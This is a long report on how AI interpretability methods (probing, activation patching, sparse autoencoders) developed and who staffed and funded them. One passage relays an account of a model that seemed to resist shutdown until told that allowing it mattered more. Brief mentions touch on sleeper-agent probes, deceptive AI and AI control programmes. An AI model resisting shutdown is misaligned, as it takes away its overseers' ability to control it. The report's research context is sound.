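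According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two teams first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig, a corporate researcher, and co-authors mainly at Harvard studied gender bias in GPT-2. They looked at how the model continued sentences such as "The nurse said that". They then replaced individual activations with the ones the model produced when "nurse" was changed to "man". A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. Their approach came from mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

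Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts at Stanford, with Kyle Richardson at the nonprofit Ai2, used the same operation to study a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the model first worked out how two words were related, for instance that every dog is an animal. To test this, they copied the relevant activations from one example into another and checked whether the answer changed as they predicted. They presented the work at the BlackboxNLP workshop.

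ROME made the technique much better known in 2022. Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the activations for the landmark's name until the model stopped answering "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few at a time, and found that restoring those in certain middle layers brought the answer back. They also edited the weights in those layers to change the fact, which probably contributed more to the paper's fame than the patching.

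Nanda's 2022 guide mistakenly credited activation patching to ROME, and newcomers who learned the field from it probably repeated the mistake. Belinkov co-wrote both ROME and the 2020 paper with Vig, so the technique passed directly from one project to the other. The mistake shifted credit between two largely academic papers, not from a university to a company.

Later work extended the method and found problems with it. Redwood Research, studying how GPT-2 chooses the right name, patched only the connection between two components to show which attention heads passed information to which others. In 2023 Peter Hase of the University of North Carolina and colleagues, including Been Kim of Google, found that ROME's patching results barely helped identify the best layer to edit, and that editing other layers often worked as well or better. The same year Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley and Nanda found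 that patching with added noise and patching with a different prompt could point to different parts of the network.

Patching by hand is slow, so Arthur Conmy and co-authors from FAR AI, University College London and Cambridge automated it in 2023. Their program works backwards from the output through the network's connections, patches each one, and discards those that barely affect the answer. In GPT-2, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for a task that involves comparing years, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy was an independent researcher at the time and later joined Google DeepMind, where he helped lead the work on Gemini probes.

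Even an automated search needs many runs of the model. Nanda and, in 2024, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a shortcut that uses the gradient, a measure of how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the stored and current activations estimates the effect of patching without running the patch. The estimate can be wrong when the effect of a change isn't proportional to its size. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this shortcut brought gradient methods back into a community whose name had originally distinguished its work from research on saliency maps.

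### Sparse autoencoders before 2023

Probing and patching normally require a researcher to decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. It converts the activations of one layer, say 512 numbers, into a longer list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of 512 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each pattern by the strength of its feature and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations.

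Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the autoencoder can give each its own feature, because most images contain only one of the two. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to label it. A heavier penalty usually makes each input easier to describe but the reconstruction less accurate.

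Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to sparse coding in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field at Cornell looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild photographs of nature using only a few at a time. They found patterns resembling small edges at various angles, similar to those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. By 2011 Andrew Ng was teaching sparse autoencoders under that name at Stanford.

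Anant Subramanian and other language researchers at Carnegie Mellon used a sparse autoencoder in 2018 to make word embeddings easier to interpret. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and Yubei Chen applied sparse coding to the activations of BERT, a transformer. They worked with Yann LeCun of Facebook and Olshausen, one of the originators of sparse coding, who had moved to Berkeley.

The work that popularized sparse autoencoders began with superposition, the Circuits team's explanation for neurons with mixed meanings. In September 2022, an Anthropic-led team described superposition in tiny networks and suggested sparse coding as one way to undo it. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported on the Alignment Forum that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features they had mixed together to create artificial data. All three worked at Conjecture, a for-profit safety startup in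 London, though people often attribute this stage to nonprofits and independent researchers.

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs Smith, Robert Huben and Sharkey trained sparse autoencoders on small language models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. Cunningham had come through the MATS programme, several of the authors volunteered with EleutherAI, and Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research. The features these autoencoders found were easier to interpret than individual neurons, according to an automated score adapted from OpenAI's work. The team also used activation patching to check that particular features affected the model's choice of name in sentences like those Redwood had studied.

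### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scale the method

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their results about three weeks later. They had broken a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Their article contained far more analysis than the Cunningham paper, with interactive pages on individual features. The two projects overlapped, so neither team could have copied its main results from the other.

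Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's article with prompting the rush of follow-up work, but they cite both papers for the method. For their May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the team amplified it, Claude described itself as the bridge. But about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never became active in a large sample of text.

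Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features for GPT-4. They replaced the penalty with a rule, taken from a 2013 paper by researchers in Toronto, that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. This let them set that number directly and made the rebuilt activations more accurate for a given number of active features. Separate changes to the autoencoder's starting weights and training objective kept dead features rare. But when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had evidently lost much of the information GPT-4 uses.

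Google DeepMind's team worked on reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error. The usual sparsity penalty makes active features weaker than they should be, so Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strong it is. The company also released a large collection of trained autoencoders, which let outsiders test the method without training their own.

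### Negative results and the position in 2026

Sparse autoencoders did badly in some of those tests. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, including Potts and Geiger from the early patching work, compared ways of detecting a concept in a model and of steering its output towards one. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives at both, and asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer.

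A month later Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested classifiers built on autoencoder features on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which good features ought to help, such as few examples or many wrong labels. The classifiers did better than ordinary probes on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Kramár and colleagues, who by then included Engels, credit one of the ordinary probes from that study as the first attention probe, the type on which they based several of their designs for Gemini.

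In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a linear probe had detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features in its own tests, and it gave autoencoder research lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that the two shared only about 30% of their features. The features an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on chance, so one autoencoder's list can't be the single correct inventory of a model's concepts.

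Some of the criticisms were also made of probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that, without an intervention, a feature shows only that some information is present, as a successful probe does. Anthropic addressed this in 2025 by moving to transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. The team could then trace how one feature led to another and test the links by intervention. For example, when Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin".

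In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still covered sparse autoencoders at length, including their dead, duplicated and unstable features. They remain a common way to explore a model, but two of the three companies that scaled sparse autoencoders have since shifted their main effort elsewhere.

### Comparing the three histories

| Method | Early published work | Who scaled it | Who tested it critically | Who often gets the credit |
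|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Hamburg, Stuttgart and Trento, 2015 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stanford and other universities | Mila, 2016 |
| Activation patching | Harvard with a corporate researcher; Stanford with Ai2; 2020 | Redwood, FAR AI with universities, Google DeepMind | North Carolina with Google, Berkeley | MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cornell, 1996; Carnegie Mellon, 2018 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Stanford, MIT, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, 2023 |

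Companies mattered most where a method needed something only they had. Testing a probe on Gemini's users requires access to Gemini, and training millions of features on GPT-4 requires GPT-4's activations and a lot of computing power. Nonprofits, students and independent researchers did much of the work on activation patching, which developed largely on GPT-2, a model anyone can download.

Universities did most of the critical testing, perhaps because they had less invested in the methods. But Google DeepMind also published unfavourable results about a technique its own team had spent most of a year on.

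Who came first depends heavily on how narrowly one defines the method. Sparse coding dates back to 1996, in neuroscience. Researchers had applied it to a transformer by 2021, and in 2022 a startup introduced the version that became popular in the mechanistic interpretability community. Anthropic can reasonably be credited with showing how much the method could reveal, but its claim to have invented the method is weak.

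Three cases cannot establish what share of interpretability methods began in universities. These three are famous and long-lived, so they leave out every idea that failed to spread. Choosing TCAV, induction heads and the logit lens instead would change the picture, since Google researchers developed the first, Anthropic discovered the second, and a pseudonymous blogger introduced the third. Publication dates are also weak evidence of influence. Anthropic's researchers could have taken sparse coding directly from neuroscience, and might have built the same autoencoders even if Sharkey and his colleagues had never posted theirs.

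## Independent researchers, training programmes and job moves

Several people who developed activation patching and sparse autoencoders had no permanent research post at the time. Arthur Conmy was an independent researcher when he helped automate patching, and later joined Google DeepMind. Hoagy Cunningham began working on sparse autoencoders through the MATS fellowship and later joined Anthropic. Careers like these make it hard to divide the research between companies, universities and nonprofits.

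### How many people there are

Nobody has taken a census of interpretability researchers. The most detailed recent attempt is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists about 70 organisations working on technical AI safety and estimates the full-time staff of each. The total is about 600, twice the same author's estimate for 2022. Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and they have an estimated 122 full-time staff in total.

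| Employer | Organisations labelled "interpretability" | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4) | 78 |
| Nonprofits | Transluce (15), Timaeus (8), Simplex (2), Decode Research (2) | 27 |
| Universities | David Bau's group (12), Max Tegmark's group (5) | 17 |

By these figures, companies employ almost two-thirds of the researchers, but giving each organisation only one label distorts the split. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although some of them probably work on other safety problems. None of Google DeepMind's 30 or OpenAI's 15 are counted, because the author filed both companies under other headings. The university row is the least reliable, because the list covers groups known for AI safety and leaves out most academic work on language models, including that of Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion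 and Mor Geva's at Tel Aviv.

The individual numbers are rough too. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had consistently raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Part of that rise came from a cruder model, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so the real error may be smaller.

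Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts researchers by subject instead of by employer. It estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering, 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and 30 to 60 on the pragmatic approach that Google DeepMind now favours. The estimates for all the interpretability subjects add up to between 380 and 930, but this total counts some people several times. Neel Nanda, for example, is listed under five subjects. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects.

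In the 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda himself estimated "a couple of hundred people", so a few hundred seems reasonable for the mechanistic community that year. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for interpretability as a whole. The 160 papers in the interpretability track at ACL and EMNLP in 2023 probably had several hundred authors, though many of them would also have worked on other subjects.

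### How the fellowships work

MATS, a nonprofit, brings fellows to Berkeley or London to work on a project with an experienced researcher. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, according to *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its records. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. The best 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked their own applicants. MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood, Apollo, Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute among the mentors' employers.

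The Supervised Program for Alignment Research, or SPAR, is less intensive. Mentees work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week, and mentors spend 2 to 10. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, including 18 on mechanistic interpretability. Its mentors have come from institutions including Google DeepMind, Redwood, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. Mentors need about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so a trainee can become a mentor quickly.

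Anthropic runs its own fellowship, with its staff as mentors. Applicants do not need a doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning work. Fellows mostly use open-weight models and publicly available services, and Anthropic expects their projects to be "aligned with our research priorities". More than 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. The round starting in January 2027 has tracks in reinforcement learning and system performance as well as safety, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

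| | MATS | SPAR | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with possible extensions of 6 to 12 months | 3 months, part-time | About 4 months |
| Pay | About $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals | Apparently none | $3,850 a week |
| Computing budget | $1,000 to $2,000 a week | Some project funding | About $15,000 a month |

Organisations' headcounts understate how much research fellows do. The 2025 list gives MATS 20 full-time staff, but 120 fellows working for 12 weeks do about 28 person-years of research. If four-fifths of them stayed for another six months, they would add 48 more. Only part of this work is on interpretability, but it is a lot for a field of a few hundred people.

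### What MATS reports about its fellows

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers, with over 19,000 citations. It reports that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. These figures cover all the subjects MATS teaches, including policy, and don't show how many alumni work on interpretability.

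MATS counts papers as its fellows' work on a broad basis. It features a paper on why chatbots tend to agree with their users, which has 19 authors, many of them Anthropic staff. MATS names only one of the 19, Meg Tong, as its fellow. It also lists a March 2026 paper under its summer 2024 cohort, so it evidently counts work that alumni publish long after they leave. This is a fair way to show what became of the fellows, but a poor measure of how much research the programme itself produced.

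The analysis of MATS's records is more useful because it gives publication rates for each cohort. Of the 295 fellows in all but the newest cohort, which had had only about six months to publish, 203 (69%) had at least one publication after the programme. The rate was 75% for fellows who stayed for an extension and 59% for the others. The extra time probably helped, but MATS may also have given extensions to the fellows whose projects were going best.

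MATS found that 75% of scholars in its spring 2024 extension had published work, counting forum posts and code as publications. Of those who had published, 57% had work accepted at a conference or similar venue, which is about 43% of all the scholars.

### One fellowship project

Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a fellowship project by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026). Anthropic's interpretability team uses sparse autoencoders to examine conversations in which a model has behaved badly. An ordinary autoencoder analyses each token separately, so if 50 features are active at every token, a 300-token answer produces 15,000 readings, many of them about grammar or word choice. Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over a whole message and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which would reduce the readings for the same answer to 50.

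They trained both kinds of autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model. In one test, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic. The new one's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much more useful to someone checking the conversation.

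Averaging also loses detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features to the ordinary ones as a full description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% using the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Anthropic asks readers to treat results in these updates as preliminary.

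The project dealt with a problem that Anthropic's team had met in its own work, including its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A university group could have run the same experiments, since Qwen's weights are public. But the article appeared on Anthropic's website, and the byline doesn't distinguish fellows from employees. A count based on company websites, like Delaney and colleagues', would credit the whole project to Anthropic.

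### Researchers with no institution

People often call fellows independent researchers, but a fellow at MATS or Anthropic has an income, a computing budget and a mentor who knows what others have already tried. A researcher with no institution has to find these alone. Sources can also disagree about whether someone is independent. Robert Krzyzanowski, a MATS alumnus who works on mechanistic interpretability, describes himself as independent, while MATS lists him under an organisation called Poseidon Research.

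The logit lens, which the pseudonymous nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, is probably the best-known contribution published without an institutional affiliation. A language model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to the activations of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a middle layer might favour "France" and the last layer "Paris", which would suggest that the layers in between had narrowed down the answer.

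The method takes little compute because it requires no training, though Saphra and Wiegreffe note that it has been criticised for giving a very incomplete account of what causes the model's answer. We can't tell from the author's pseudonym whether they had a research job, so the post is better evidence that ideas can spread without an institution's backing than that its author worked outside an institution.

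Conmy's work on automated patching is a clearer case of independent research, though his co-authors had institutional backing. Cunningham's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders was partly independent, since its authors included both volunteers and Lee Sharkey, an Apollo employee.

Some useful projects need few resources. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that seemed to resist being shut down. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused, because shutting down conflicted with an earlier instruction to finish some maths problems. When the team told the model in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. Nanda said that anyone could do this kind of research with a good open-weight model.

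These cases show that people without a research position can do influential work, but not how often they do. Lists of organisations leave out almost everyone who doesn't belong to one. The logit lens is well known in the field, but an independent researcher whose project fails may leave no record.

### How job moves change the credit

Many researchers who have worked on interpretability have moved between sectors, some more than once. The table gives examples.

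| Researcher | Earlier positions | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture (startup), then Apollo Research (then a nonprofit) | Goodfire |
| Arthur Conmy | Independent | Google DeepMind |
| Hoagy Cunningham | MATS | Anthropic |
| Nina Panickssery | MATS | Anthropic |
| Joshua Engels | MIT | Google DeepMind |
| Joseph Bloom | MATS, then Decode Research (nonprofit) | UK AI Security Institute |
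| Marius Hobbhahn | Doctoral and independent research, then MATS | Apollo Research |

Sharkey's work on sparse autoencoders counted towards a startup in 2022 and a nonprofit in 2023. He has since moved to Goodfire, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, so his new work on the subject would count towards a company. A drop in the nonprofit total could therefore reflect a researcher changing jobs rather than nonprofits losing interest in the subject.

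Classifying old papers by their authors' current employers would be even more misleading. The 2023 autoencoder paper has five authors, none of whom wrote it as a company employee. But Cunningham and Sharkey have both since joined companies, so this method would raise the companies' fractional share from zero to at least 0.40. The affiliations printed on a paper are usually a better guide, although they can be wrong if an author moves before publication. Sharkey and colleagues note Jeff Wu's move to Anthropic in a footnote, which an automatic count would probably miss.

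Most of the moves in the table are to companies, but the people listed are well known, and company hires are easy to notice. MATS alumni have also joined research groups at UC Berkeley and Mila, and Bau's group at Northeastern. Moves between companies, such as the Circuits researchers' move from OpenAI to Anthropic and Nick Cammarata's later move to Goodfire, don't change a count by sector.

Some people leave safety research. When MATS surveyed its earlier alumni, three said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and one of those jobs also included alignment.

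### Do fellowships widen the field or staff company projects?

Fellowships may bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on interpretability. They may also give company researchers extra help on projects their company already wanted done. A single fellowship can do both. Panickssery was a MATS fellow in 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and wrote a paper on steering Llama 2 by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which won an award at ACL 2024. She then joined Anthropic and has since mentored fellows at MATS and SPAR.

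The entry requirements support the more favourable view. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook, and welcomes technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have no stake in the programme, call MATS a key point of entry for people from outside the field.

But MATS accepted only about one applicant in 18 for summer 2026, and its scoring favoured people with relevant experience. On the track that includes interpretability, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 for applicants with a distant background, so one who got 80 out of 100 in all three categories would total 64, while one with the same marks and experience that directly matched the projects would total 80. This makes entry harder for the outsiders MATS says it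 wants, though it may be a sensible way to choose people who can finish a project in 12 weeks. Many fellows were also already on an academic path. MATS reported that 48% of the winter 2023–24 scholars were studying for a degree.

The fact that 75% of alumni work in the field is weak evidence that MATS brought them into it, because people who apply already want to work in the field. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. MATS has the application records to try this, but its published analysis of publication rates covers only people who got in.

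In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills clearly benefit the field, but a stronger CV may only help one qualified applicant get a job ahead of another. Those who replied were probably more engaged and successful than those who did not.

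There is good evidence that mentors influence what fellows work on. MATS mentors choose their own fellows, and Anthropic requires projects to fit its priorities. SPAR's advertisement for mentors, *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, promises them help with their projects. Companies can also use fellowships to find staff. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time. This fits the conference counts, in which Google DeepMind researchers appear on far more safety papers than the company leads.

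Anthropic pays its fellows a stipend equivalent to about $200,000 a year, and MATS pays the equivalent of about $65,000 a year plus housing and meals, so the complaint that fellows are unpaid labour could only be true of SPAR. However, when a Google DeepMind employee mentors a MATS fellow, a nonprofit pays the fellow, and Google may get useful research without paying for it. The fellow gets expert supervision in return, and other groups benefit too because the results are usually public.

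Some fellows have set up organisations with their own agendas, which suggests that the programmes do not only serve companies. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how models develop during training while he was in Hubinger's group on deceptive AI, and he now runs Timaeus, which specialises in that question. Hobbhahn, who had the same mentor, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Both accounts come from MATS's recruitment page, which has reason to feature successes, but both organisations do their own research. MATS estimates that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation.

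The evidence that company staff shape fellows' projects is stronger than the evidence that they control what fellows do later. Measuring the extent of their influence would require records of who proposed each project and whether the fellow was still working on the mentor's subject a few years later. Neither MATS nor Anthropic appears to have published such records.

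## Who has paid for the work

The main visible funders of interpretability research have changed over the past decade. The US Defense Department paid for the largest early programme, which was on explainable AI. From about 2021, philanthropists worried about advanced AI supported much of the mechanistic research outside companies, while AI companies paid for their own teams. Investors have since put more money into one startup, Goodfire, than any donor is known to have given to interpretability. Most of the nonprofits that employ interpretability researchers depend on donors. University salaries and ordinary science grants have supported research throughout, but nobody has added them up.

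### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began planning a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and paid for research from 2017 to 2021. It wanted explanations for people who have to act on an AI system's advice, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why the system flagged some activity for investigation. DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The universities it funded included Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

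DARPA's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) gives $11.1 million for the programme in the 2017 fiscal year. A year later, DARPA (2019) reported $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and requested $26.1 million for 2020. These figures total about $73 million, which shows the programme's rough size but not its final cost, because it leaves out 2021 and more than a third of it is the 2020 request. That request could still change, as the 2019 figure did after DARPA originally asked for $22 million.

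Some of this money reached universities through companies. Charles River Analytics led one team on a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million. Its partners included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Other awards were much smaller. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports $808,450 over four years for work on theories of explanation, probably as part of the psychology team.

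The teams developed new kinds of saliency map, causal models and extensions of MIT's Network Dissection. They also ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. Such studies matter because an accurate explanation of a model may still not help the person reading it. The programme's managers concluded that no single type of explanation suits everyone, since a doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They had expected explainable systems to be less accurate, but found some evidence that training a system to give explanations can improve its performance.

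In 2019, DARPA still planned to refine a computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work, but the psychology team it funded never managed to build one. The team's descriptive account of how people use explanations did help the other teams design their studies. DARPA also gave up its plan to test all the systems on common problems, because it learned more by letting the teams work on different ones.

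### Government money after 2025

In July 2025 the White House returned to the subject in *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. DARPA defines AI control as ways to make systems reliably do what people intend. According to Breaking Defense, the plan's stated reason was that experts often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

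The resulting programme, AI Forge, is a joint effort by DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), sets five interpretability challenges. One is to find the internal mechanisms behind a model's decisions and predict how they will behave under stress, which is close to the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic". Another is to trace a failure through a long series of interactions without seeing the model's internals. The other three concern automated explanations, AI agents, and ways to judge AI-generated science when it goes beyond human expertise.

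*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gave a funding range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gave the first-round limit as $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, in *About AI Forge*. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately, and the programme provides cloud computing or model credits.

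Only American universities and military academies can apply for this DARPA funding, so neither a nonprofit such as Transluce nor an independent researcher can lead a project. Each university may submit one proposal per round across all three subjects, so interpretability researchers may have to compete with colleagues in robustness to be their university's applicant. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, which rules out many people in an international field.

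Universities are clearly interested in DARPA's *AI Forge* programme, whose page reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is too early to say what the programme will produce.

The UK's AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects on society more than the internals of models. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, includes interpretability among its many research areas. Its backers outside government include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

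### Open Philanthropy and other donors

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the most visible donor. In 2021 it invited proposals on AI alignment from anyone, including companies and independent researchers, for up to $1 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*). Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the section on interpretability, which asked for research towards the ability to "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated (Olah 2021, *Interpretability*).

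Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records awards totaling $14,459,002 in April 2022. Six of the named recipients appear to have been in the interpretability group. Four were at universities: David Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Roger Grosse at Toronto. The other two, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, were listed without an institution. MacDiarmid later worked on Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents.

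Open Philanthropy did not break the total down by subject. If those six were the only interpretability recipients and none received more than the advertised limit of $1 million, interpretability research got at most $6 million, or about two-fifths of the money. Open Philanthropy also gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on language models.

Open Philanthropy has funded companies too. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* lists a $230,000 grant to the startup Leap Labs for interpretability methods that work on any type of model. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on a call for proposals covering 21 areas of technical safety. Its *Request for Proposals* includes model transparency among them, but the $40 million was for the whole call, so it gives little idea of what interpretability researchers received.

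Other donors have mostly funded interpretability as part of broader programs. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave about $7 million to 37 AI safety projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, which commissioned the *Open Problems* review, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety.

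The Long-Term Future Fund gives smaller grants, often a few months' stipend for one person. A project can combine such grants with other support. Cunningham and colleagues' influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders had several funders, none of which paid for all of it. The fund supported Logan Riggs Smith, Open Philanthropy supported Robert Huben, and MATS helped Hoagy Cunningham. OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI.

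### Thanks in safety papers

Acknowledgements give a broader view of who funds published research. In the conference tracker, 120 safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 acknowledge the Future of Life Institute. A few missed acknowledgements would not change Open Philanthropy's first place.

These figures cover all safety research, so they don't show who funded the interpretability papers. They also count acknowledgements regardless of the amount given, so a paper that acknowledges a $10,000 stipend counts as much as one that acknowledges a $1 million grant, and one large grant to a university group could be counted ten times if ten papers acknowledge it.

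The method probably understates the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution, because many of its recipients are new to research and may publish on a forum or use the funded time to find a job. It may also understate Open Philanthropy's, because Open Philanthropy has supported MATS and a MATS fellow might thank only MATS. The 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 whose text the tracker could search. Universities, companies and public science agencies presumably funded most of the others.

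### What companies and investors spend

No major AI company appears to publish an interpretability budget. Outsiders can estimate one by multiplying a team's size by an assumed cost per person, but the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If Anthropic has about 40 interpretability researchers, the rough estimate in the 2025 list of safety organisations, they would cost $12 million a year at $300,000 each and $40 million at $1 million each. Neither figure includes computing, which could easily cost more than the salaries when a team trains autoencoders on its company's largest models.

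Company funding for outside researchers is easier to trace. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling future AI systems, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It suggested interpretability as one of the subjects. Anthropic spends roughly $125,000 on each four-month fellowship, judging by its advertised stipend and computing budget.

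In August 2026, Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, announced grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's service for training and adapting models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests studying, among other things, the mechanisms by which training on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave more generally. The credits are useful for such experiments but don't cover living expenses, so applicants need a salary from elsewhere.

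Smaller firms also pay for academic work. Mace AI, which tests companies' AI agents for weaknesses, is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety in 2026–27. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026), Mace AI's chief scientist thinks universities generate ideas the firm could not produce alone.

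Investors have provided much larger sums. Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be interpretable, raised about $9 million in 2024.

Goodfire can spend its $207 million of investment over several years, including on sales and products, whereas DARPA's figures are annual budgets for a research programme. The investment is nearly three times what DARPA budgeted for explainable AI from 2017 to 2020, but the two amounts are not directly comparable. Goodfire's valuation is an even worse measure of research funding, because it only reflects what investors thought the whole company was worth.

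### Why the figures don't add up to a total

| Source | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's explainable AI programme | 2017–2020 | $73 million, including a $26 million request | Explainable AI |
| Open Philanthropy's first alignment call | 2022 | $14.5 million | Alignment, including interpretability |
| OpenAI's grants | 2023 | $10 million | Control of future AI, including interpretability |
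| Goodfire's investors | 2024–2026 | $207 million | The whole company |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10 million | Science of AI safety |
| UK Alignment Project | 2025 | £15 million at launch | Alignment, including interpretability |
| AI Forge | 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Interpretability, control and robustness |

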